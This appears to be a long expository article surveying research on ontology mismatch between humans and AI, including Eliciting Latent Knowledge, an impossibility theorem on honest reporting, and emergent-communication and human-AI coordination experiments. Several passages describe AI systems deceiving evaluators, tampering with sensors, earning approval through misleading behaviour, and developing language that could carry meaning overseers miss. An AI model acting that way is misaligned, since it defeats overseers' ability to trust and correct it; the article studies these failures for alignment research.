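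In the test case, an agent believes that its corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best translation the program found, the new end squares correspond to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square corresponds to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

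The right end is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. If its goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right end", but wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left end", which is now the middle square. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, and neither model records which one the designer meant.

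Translating an end square into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, as de Blanc observes of states in general, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The program also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent whose search stopped at one of the others might have adopted a different goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Adding a fifth square is also a much smaller change to an ontology than losing atoms.

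Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the agent's theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it that the agent might learn to manipulate.

### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, starts from the problem that sensor readings can be manipulated. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's recording and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many action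 sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks good.

The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, or it could not predict the video so well. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it on simple cases, where they know what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in hard ones.

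"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator works out the human concept from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

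| What happens | A person's verdict | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief fakes the video and takes it | Still there | Gone | Still there | No |

The translator and the human simulator give the same answers on all the training cases, so the data cannot favour either of them. If the training data includes a few hidden thefts, people will mislabel them, and training will penalise the translator for being right. The human simulator's concept is much like "grue". It means "still there" in the cases that people can check and "looks as if it is still there" in all the others.

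### Why better data may not settle it

One improvement is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But one that simulated an extremely thorough observer, who checks every trick a person could think of, would do as well on these cases as the translator. It would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

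Christiano and colleagues argue that AI assistants may not be able to teach people the physics, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it. A future system might predict how proteins fold long before anyone, with any amount of help, could say why a particular protein folds as it does. If people instead adopted the system's model of the world without an explanation, in the worst case that model would contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

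Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. They think the difference is unlikely to be as clean as in the usual illustration, where a system represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. A system might instead make predictions about society using principles of how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which a person would not recognise the system's variables as abstractions of any kind.

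A mismatch also affects which reporter training is likely to produce. Developers could penalise complexity to favour the translator over the human simulator, but this works only while the two ontologies are close enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but these definitions get longer as the ontologies move apart, and beyond some point the simulator is simpler and the penalty favours it. For example, to count the people in a room, a translator for a predictor that represents the world as quantum fields might have to work its way up through atoms, molecules and bodies.

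The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which is to reward a reporter whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, since an honest reporter can reuse inferences the predictor has already made.

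Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a possible situation where it fails, so their counterexamples don't show how often such failures would occur. Real networks may mostly use human concepts. They also suggest that people might recognise the right correspondence once they had the system's model in front of them. If aliens handed us the code of a simulation we live in, finding ourselves in it might take a few years, far less time than working out the code from scratch.

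### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. It represents the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows stand for causes and special nodes stand for the system's decisions and its reward. In the main example, a system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Nobody has measured sunshine, so the developers cannot directly reward the system for being right about it.

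An answer is honest, by their definition, if it is the most probable value under the system's own model. A system is robustly capable if its behaviour earns the highest expected reward in every set of conditions under consideration. An evaluator, either a person or a mechanism, rewards the answers it judges correct.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because giving the evaluator's answer earns more reward than giving its own. For example, if the hospital's engineers regularly overlook faults that appear only at night, a capable system will call a plan with such a fault "safe". Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

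The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions. If the training method selects only for robust capability in training, it may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove this by comparing a reward for true answers with a reward for matching the evaluator. While the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour maximises both rewards. A system that pursues the second reward therefore does perfectly in training, and the method does not rule it out.

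The theorem depends on training being indifferent between solutions with equal scores. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these solutions than others, and this bias could favour the honest system. The theorem rules out certainty for methods that judge a system only by its behaviour, but it does not give a probability of failure. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from inside the system as a way forward.

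The theorem also assumes that the system's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers to one of them in a language both sides share. Friedl and colleagues say that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and that without the assumption it would be hard even to define an honest answer, since a question might correspond to nothing in the system's model. The theorem therefore describes a failure that can occur even when people and the system share every concept. It is not evidence that concepts diverge, and a mismatch would be a further problem.

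### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Developers might interpret feedback better if they knew what the evaluators believed when they gave it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a simulated robot hand that earned approval for holding its fingers in front of a ball, because people watching the video thought it was grasping the ball. Someone who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as approval of grasping.

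Lang and Forré treat a person's ontology as a function that says how strongly each of a set of features is present in a course of events. A person's feedback on an observation o is then

G(o) = Σ ε(o)ᵢ · Rᵢ,

where ε(o)ᵢ is how strongly the person believes feature i to be present and Rᵢ is how much they value it. With ε known and enough varied feedback, one can solve for the values. But suppose that the engineers believe a plan to be safe exactly to the degree that it passes its tests. Their feedback then reveals only the sum of the values they place on safety and on passing, and says nothing about a plan that has one without the other.

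Nobody has a list of the features people think in, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute would be good enough. A substitute is good enough if it leaves no ambiguity like the one about tests and if a linear function, which only adds up weighted features, can translate its features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model. This would work well if the model's features are close to human ones, but under a severe ontology mismatch they would not be.

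### Yudkowsky and Wentworth on alien ontologies

Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have the best-known dispute about how severe the mismatch will be. Yudkowsky had written that an AI system does not think in human concepts and "is utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this belief explains most of the difference between their forecasts.

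Wentworth describes what would follow if Yudkowsky were right about ontologies. A system could not reliably follow instructions, because the words would have no faithful counterpart in its ontology. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted that version and needed fewer resources. People who looked inside the system would find only rough correlations with human ideas. Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He presents the total failure of translation as a simplification, and thinks it more likely that a faithful translation exists but is very long in the system's terms, so developers would need great precision to instil it. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of roughly 10 to 20%.

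Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post is more moderate than the passage about alien minds. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since nothing in the environment is easy in itself. A machine that never experiences effort might classify problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky grants that it might still have some counterpart of the human concept.

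In his view, human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) are heavily reflective. If he is right, finding that people and machines share the concept of an electron would be only weak evidence that they share the concept of harm. Other readers doubted that reflective concepts are so special, since people could presumably learn what an extraterrestrial species values or finds easy by observing it from outside.

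Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably aim a system at any target its builders choose, even when the system has a good enough concept of that target. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. So proof that AI systems share our concepts would settle only part of the argument about risk.

### A system that can predict people

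Several readers of Wentworth's post thought the worry about alien ontologies was self-defeating, because a system that can predict and persuade people must have a good model of how they think, and language models already discuss human ideas in human terms. One reader argued that a mind with a wholly foreign ontology could not understand our physics books either, and would have to redo centuries of experiments before it became dangerous. Another argued, as commenters on Wentworth's earlier proposal had, that any good predictor of people will represent their values somewhere.

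Wentworth replied with an extreme case, though he said he expected something closer to what the readers did. In it, an AI system models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model includes people and everything they will say, but the system never uses a concept such as "person" or "promise" to reach a conclusion. It could pass a written exam by predicting which marks on the paper would cause the grader, as a physical object, to award points. To give this system a goal in its own concepts, someone would have to specify the goal in terms of quantum fields.

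A reader asked why this matters if the system always behaves as though it understood. Another participant answered that it matters once the overseer is no longer there to predict. During training, "the overseer approves" might coincide with a pattern of sound waves in one part of a room. A system that has learned to aim for the sound waves will still aim for them after the overseer has left. Testing on held-out examples would not reveal the problem, because the overseer was in the room for those too.

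No computer could run such a model, which weakens the example considerably. A real system has to compress, and describing people by their beliefs and desires compresses human behaviour very well.

A more realistic answer, which doesn't rely on quantum fields, assumes that the system understands human concepts perfectly well but doesn't think in them. One participant compared people to a four-year-old who believes that the government does bad things because there are Evil people in it, and that the solution is to replace them with Good people. An adult can predict what the child will say about any politician, but wouldn't plan anything using the child's categories because they describe the world too poorly. The adult can easily find something heavy if the child asks for it, but has no faithful way to provide a government of Good people, even though the adult knows exactly what the child means.

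## Experiments in which artificial agents invent or change a language

Researchers have studied on a small scale how often trained systems end up with words or concepts that people cannot follow, which the theoretical arguments do not establish. They give artificial agents a task the agents can do only by communicating, then examine the code the agents develop. Most of the classic experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used neural networks that were tiny by today's standards.

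### The signalling game

Nearly all of these experiments are versions of the signalling game, which David Lewis illustrated with the lantern code of Paul Revere's ride. A sender sees which of n states the world is in and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of n actions. Each state has exactly one right action, and both players earn a reward if the receiver chooses it.

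A code is perfect if every state has its own signal and the receiver responds correctly to all of them. The sender can use any of the n signals for the first state, any of the remaining n − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives

n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1

perfect codes. With five states there are 120. A pair that settles on any one of them succeeds 100% of the time in self-play, where each agent plays with the partner it trained with.

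In cross-play, a sender from one pair plays with a receiver from another. If the two pairs arrived at their codes independently and at random, the sender's signal for a given state is equally likely to stand for any of the n states in the receiver's code. They succeed 1/n of the time on average, or 20% with five states, so the receiver would do as well by guessing. Individual pairings vary. Of the 120 codes the sender might have, 1 matches the receiver's completely, 10 match it on three states, 20 on two, 45 on one and 44 on none. With 20 states, average success in cross-play falls to 5% while self-play stays at 100%, so a high score between two systems that trained together is no evidence that anyone else could understand them.

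Agents that learn by trial and error may also get stuck before they reach a perfect code. Suppose the sender uses one signal for two of the five states and two interchangeable signals for a third. The pair then succeeds 80% of the time, and neither agent can improve on this by changing only its own behaviour.

In the basic game the states are given and only their labels vary. If there are fewer signals than objects, the agents also have to group the objects. With two signals for a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, they could group by colour or by shape, but they could also put the red square with the blue circle and the red circle with the blue square. All three groupings leave the receiver with two objects to choose from, so the agents get no more reward for the groupings that people have words for.

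### Languages invented from scratch

An early experiment gave grounds for optimism. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained agents to move around a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark, and could utter any of 20 symbols that initially meant nothing. The researchers rewarded agents for reusing popular symbols, to keep the vocabulary small. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents, and the researchers labelled these symbols with words such as "GOTO" and "GREEN". The symbol for the action usually came first, because the listener could then set off towards the middle of the landmarks before it heard which one to visit. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

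This code is compositional, in that each part of a message contributes separately to its meaning, as in "green square". The researchers chose the English labels, and one test suggests that the labels don't fit exactly. When two landmarks had the same colour, the listener went to the point midway between them, although the speaker's goal was to send it to one of them. For the listener, the symbol labelled "GREEN" worked more like "the centre of the green things". When there is only one green landmark, both meanings pick out the same point, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds.

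Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, warned that results like this made human-like language look too easy to obtain. In their game, one agent sees an object whose colour, style and shape each have four possible values. The other agent cannot see the object and has to find out two of these properties by asking questions. In each of two rounds, each agent utters one symbol.

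With 64 symbols each, the agents succeeded almost every time in training but only 25.6% of the time on objects the researchers had held back for testing, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The answering agent had mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols to identify the whole object, so the pair had no agreed code for a new combination of properties. The researchers then allowed 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, exactly enough to give every property its own word. The agents still didn't use the symbols that way, and the meaning of a second-round answer depended on the first answer.

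Stable meanings developed only after the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The first symbol, for example, then always meant blue when the agent was answering the question about colour. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's argument that a mind with limited memory has a reason to form general concepts. It also fits the less comforting converse, that a mind with ample memory lacks this reason, since the agents with spare capacity formed a code that was useless for anything new.

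### Success without human concepts

Agents can communicate well about photographs without sorting them as people do. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt an earlier game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees two photographs, one marked as the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the same photographs in random order and has to pick the target. An image-recognition network trained on human categories, such as "beaver", supplied both agents with their input.

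Bouchacourt and Baroni checked whether pictures that were similar in one agent's internal activity were also similar in the other's. The similarities correlated at 0.98 between the two agents but at only 0.33 between either agent and the input. Two pictures of avocados scored 0.82 for similarity in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone scored 0.02 in the input but 0.94 in the sender. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, the agents still picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

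In a second version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, which should have made knowing the kind more useful. Only 19 of 100 pairs learned to communicate, and the best of them still scored 87% on noise.

The agents only had to tell two pictures apart, and any reliable difference is enough for that. Wentworth's hypothesis is about information that helps with many predictions, so this game hardly tests it. But the result counts against taking successful communication between two systems as a sign that they share human concepts. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out another limit of such studies. Their vision networks are usually fixed, so the studies measure how a code relates to its input but not how communicating might change what the agents see.

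Invented codes can also lack a basic efficiency of human language, in which common words tend to be short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), an artificial speaker sent messages about 1,000 inputs, some of which came up a thousand times as often as others. In one setting, with 40 available symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, and the most common inputs got the longest messages. The corresponding average for English words is 3.7 letters.

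The researchers traced this to the listener, whose network responded more distinctly to long messages even before training. The speaker also faced no penalty for length. When the researchers added one, the average length fell to 7.2 and common inputs got shorter messages, but a large enough penalty stopped the agents from communicating at all. People in laboratory experiments also prefer longer messages if these take no extra effort. This suggests that human language is shaped partly by the effort of speaking, which machines may not share.

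### Agents that start from human language

Today's language models begin with human language, so they are more like agents that learn to imitate people before they train on a task. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the computer scientist Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues trained such an agent to negotiate. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. A network first learned to imitate these dialogues and then practised against a copy of itself, with its score as the reward.

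When the researchers trained both negotiating agents, the agents' language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one agent and trained the other, adding a round of imitating people after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained agent beat the frozen copy by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. An agent that only imitated people scored slightly higher against them, at 4.7, partly because it reached a deal in 77% of its negotiations, compared with 67% for the agent trained with reinforcement learning. Much of what that agent had learned from reinforcement evidently worked only against its training partner.

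Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied this kind of drift with a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. They tested each speaker with the artificial listener that had trained alongside it and then with people.

| How the speaker learned | Success with its trained partner | Success with people |
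|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% (chance) |
| Imitating human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption model, with reward used to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

The KL penalty, which keeps a model's probabilities close to their starting values, prevented some of the damage, but people still understood the speaker less well than one that had never trained on the task.

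Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish drift in structure, in meaning and in use. Drift in structure produces sentences that are no longer good English, such as one ending in "camping camping". A separate language model can detect it because it gives such sentences a low probability. Drift in meaning leaves a sentence fluent but no longer true of the picture, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. A model that has learned which captions go with which pictures can often detect this. In drift of use (pragmatic drift), the sentence is fluent and true, but the trained listener infers more from it than a person would. They measured this only by the gap between the listener's success and people's.

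One experiment tested whether use can drift on its own by having a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so every sentence was good English and true. When the reward could change only how the speaker chose, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When it could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The two agents had presumably learned to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture.

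The drop for people is small, but the speaker could choose from only about five captions per picture. A system that writes its own sentences has far more freedom. If the hospital trained its planning system together with a second system that reviews the plans, the planning system might come to use "this plan is safe" to convey something to the reviewer that the engineers would miss. Checking the sentence's grammar or literal truth would not reveal it.

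### Early remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is to stop the reward from changing the language. In the most successful method in the table, Lazaridou and colleagues froze the caption model, had it propose 20 captions and used the reward only to learn which one to send. This improved success with people from 78% to 86%. But the speaker could send only captions that the frozen model proposed. They also expected the method to work poorly with a general language model, whose proposals might not suit the task.

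If the reward can change the language itself, something else has to keep the words tied to their meanings. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used pictures for this. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on this reward alone raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the score for the intermediate English from 27.2 to 12.4.

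A reward for fluent English brought the English back up to 21.6, but fluent English can still fail to convey the intended meaning. In the researchers' illustration, an agent that needs to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" could satisfy such a reward by saying that democracy is a political system. They therefore added a reward for English that a separate model could match to a picture of the scene, and the English score rose to 23.7. The German also improved, to 27.9, so in this game keeping the English intelligible did not make the German worse. The method suits sentences about visible things, but it is hard to see what picture would preserve the meaning of "safe" or "consent".

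Imitation of human data can be combined with self-play without using pictures. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared different orders of the two and found it best to use all the human data first. Agents that invented a language and then learned the human one needed far more examples. The researchers also trained 50 agents on the same 10,000 examples, differing only in their random starting points. How well these agents performed with one another varied, and they did slightly better with their own partners. In terms of the signalling game, the human data had ruled out most of the possible codes but left more than one.

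Seeded iterated learning imitates the way that languages pass between generations. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the steps are as follows:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a short time.
3. Have the teacher produce a set of example messages.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate them, and start again.

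The idea is that a student with little time to learn picks up the regular parts of the teacher's language but not its private quirks. In the same translation game, this approach raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English score, whereas ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Mixing in enough human data also preserved the English score, but the German gain was up to 3.6 points smaller.

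When the researchers stopped the teacher-student cycle partway and continued with ordinary training, the agents' English deteriorated sharply while their task score kept rising. Rare words drifted even while the cycle was running. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), combined the cycle with mixing in human data because each method had a weakness. Mixing in human data could lead to a collapse late in training, and the cycle made the agents worse at predicting real human text.

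### From small agents to large models

Language drifted in these experiments because the agents were rewarded for results and the reader changed along with the writer, so nothing kept the messages intelligible to anyone else. This cause doesn't depend on the size of the networks. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is in a similar position, because it is the main reader of its own chain of thought.

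Drift should be slower in large models than in these agents, for two reasons, though neither removes its cause. An agent that only describes cartoons loses little if "tree" comes to mean the ground, but a large model uses the word in thousands of contexts, and a change that helps in one may do harm in others. A large model also starts with much better English than the translation agents, which sometimes produced non-words such as "acacgame" for rare terms.

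The small experiments are least informative about systems that outperform people. Anyone could have played these games, and the researchers could tell when a message had drifted because they always knew the right answer. None of the agents needed a concept that people lack, so drift in their words is better evidence about conventions than about Kim's region M−H, the concepts that only machines have.

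### Conventions in groups of language models

Large language models can form new conventions without further training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each member of a pair named one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt listed its last five games and did not mention a group. With three of the four models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, every copy was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The models' parameters never changed, so the convention existed only in the lists of recent games.

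Mathematically, each letter in the signalling game should win equally often, but some won much more often than others, even when single copies of a model had no initial preference. One model, choosing between Q and M, picked M 50.8% of the time in its first game and 56.3% in its third, because it responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until the group settled on M.

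Such a bias helps separate groups of the same model understand each other. If groups settle on M nine times in ten, two of them will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% without the bias. But the favoured letters differed between models, and people have no particular reason to share any model's preference. Testing one copy in isolation would not have revealed the bias.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a coordination game from their training data and known to repeat whatever worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this strategy would prevent a group from agreeing, since different pairs succeed first with different letters. When they asked several models about the game, every answer assumed a single opponent.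 The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reciting a known outcome. The reply matters less for mutual intelligibility, because any letter is as good as any other and the models never had to form a concept.

Established conventions could also change. When the researchers added enough copies that always used the losing letter, the whole group switched. In experiments with people, the threshold is about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One model's groups abandoned the weaker letter even without the added copies. If the same holds for words, a few people who insisted on ordinary usage might keep some groups of models to that usage, but could have no effect on others. Flint Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups of people and models to future work.

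## Experiments in which people and AI systems must coordinate

When a person and an AI system play a cooperative game, their joint score roughly measures how well each understands the other. Most of this research uses the card game Hanabi or a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Agents that learned either game by practising with copies of themselves played very well with those copies but poorly with people.

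### Private codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and regains one when it discards a card or completes a stack. Three wrong plays end the game, and the best possible score is 25.

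Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify the colour and number of all 25 cards it has to play. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Even beginners, for example, assume that a single red card is safe to play if a partner points it out for no obvious reason.

The researchers then compared agents from ten separate training runs. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when agents from different runs played together, and some agents scored almost nothing with any unfamiliar partner. As in the signalling game, the agents had learned incompatible codes. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play.

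A simpler type of agent, which remembered only the last move, settled on nearly the same code in every run. It mostly gave number hints, which typically meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the short memory partly explains this consistency, because it allows far fewer strategies. Kottur and colleagues had likewise obtained stable word meanings only after they restricted their agents' memory.

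Some codes are hard for people to use even when they know the rules. HatBot, a hand-written program designed for five players, uses a single hint to tell each of its four partners what to do. It numbers the recommendations it can make, such as playing the second card. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 7 and the best moves for the four partners are 3, 6, 1 and 5. The sum is 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives the hint that stands for 7. The partner whose number is 6 can see the other three hands, works out 3, 1 and 5, and finds that only 6 gives the right remainder.

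Bard and colleagues think people could learn this code. They consider a related code, which conveys the cards themselves, impractical for people because it requires too much bookkeeping. A program using a variant of the related code averaged 24.89 points with five players, while SmartBot, a strong program with more ordinary rules, averaged 20.25. So people may understand a convention and still be unable to follow it during a game.

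### Overcooked and the cost of expecting a perfect partner

Self-play had produced superhuman systems for chess and Go, but it failed in cooperative games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain the difference in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. A competitive system can safely plan for a perfect opponent, because any mistake the opponent makes only helps it, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In their example, the system picks an option worth 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but the partner replies badly and they get 1 point, the worst possible outcome.

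The researchers tested this in a version of Overcooked, with two cooks in a small kitchen who put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate these players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the imitator as its partner. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored significantly higher overall than agents that had trained only with other agents. It did better in three of the kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

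The other agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for someone to deliver its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where the choice between walking clockwise and anticlockwise is only a convention, the agents usually expected everyone to walk in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People gradually learned to work around such habits, which may be why the human-trained agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation.

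Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that practising with an erratic imitator prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They thought it unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, later got good results from variety alone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately in self-play and saves each one at the start of training, halfway and at the end. It then trains a new agent to work with all 96 of these frozen partners, so the new agent has to adapt to partners that can't adapt to it.

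In a test with 114 human partners, this agent delivered significantly more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a mixed population, or with a human imitator. Training without the half-trained and untrained partners reduced its deliveries with a simulated human from 10.6 per game to 4.7. A person who moves slowly and hesitates is more like a half-trained agent than an expert one. However, the human imitator had learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so the study doesn't rule out that good human data would help.

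Training with partners who have varied habits also doesn't prepare an agent for a person whose goals differ from theirs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had pursued the standard reward, so it had never played with one that had other preferences.

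Agents have since become better partners in some kitchens. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a varied set of conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), teams of a person and an agent still generally scored lower than teams of two agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the 40 participants' experience with the game.

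Human pairs may still be better than human-agent teams at building a shared strategy as they play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports studies in which human pairs improved from one episode to the next but teams of a person and an agent did not, although the people in mixed teams tended to take over the deliveries. The mixed teams' scores may have stayed flat only because the agent was easy to work with from the start.

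### Other-play

Other-play is a training method that directly removes arbitrary codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine better levers and always score 1. Agents trained separately may settle on different levers, so when paired they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do much better if both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

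The method finds this answer as follows:

1. List the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. The nine equal levers can swap places freely. In Hanabi, the five colours can, in 120 different orders.
2. Before each practice game, give each player a random relabelling of its own, so that a card one player sees as red may be blue to the other.
3. Play the game and adjust the strategy to raise the shared score.
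4. When training is over, remove the relabellings and let the agent meet new partners.

Self-play maximises two players' expected score. Other-play maximises the average of that score over all relabellings of one player's strategy, such as swapping red and blue. A pair that uses red hints to mean "play your newest card" will fail under other-play, because the partner may see the hint as blue. Number hints still work because a 1 always has to come before a 2, so the numbers can't be swapped.

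In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding an extra training task, predicting whether a card is playable, raised the average to 22.07. The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45% and 85% of games, respectively. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, but that score was evidently a poor guide to how it would do with people.

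Other-play's relabelling does not prevent all private codes. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that other-play can also leave several equally good but incompatible strategies, so designers need a rule for choosing among them. Designers also have to know the relabellings beforehand, and in *OvercookedV2* (2025) these depend on each kitchen's layout.

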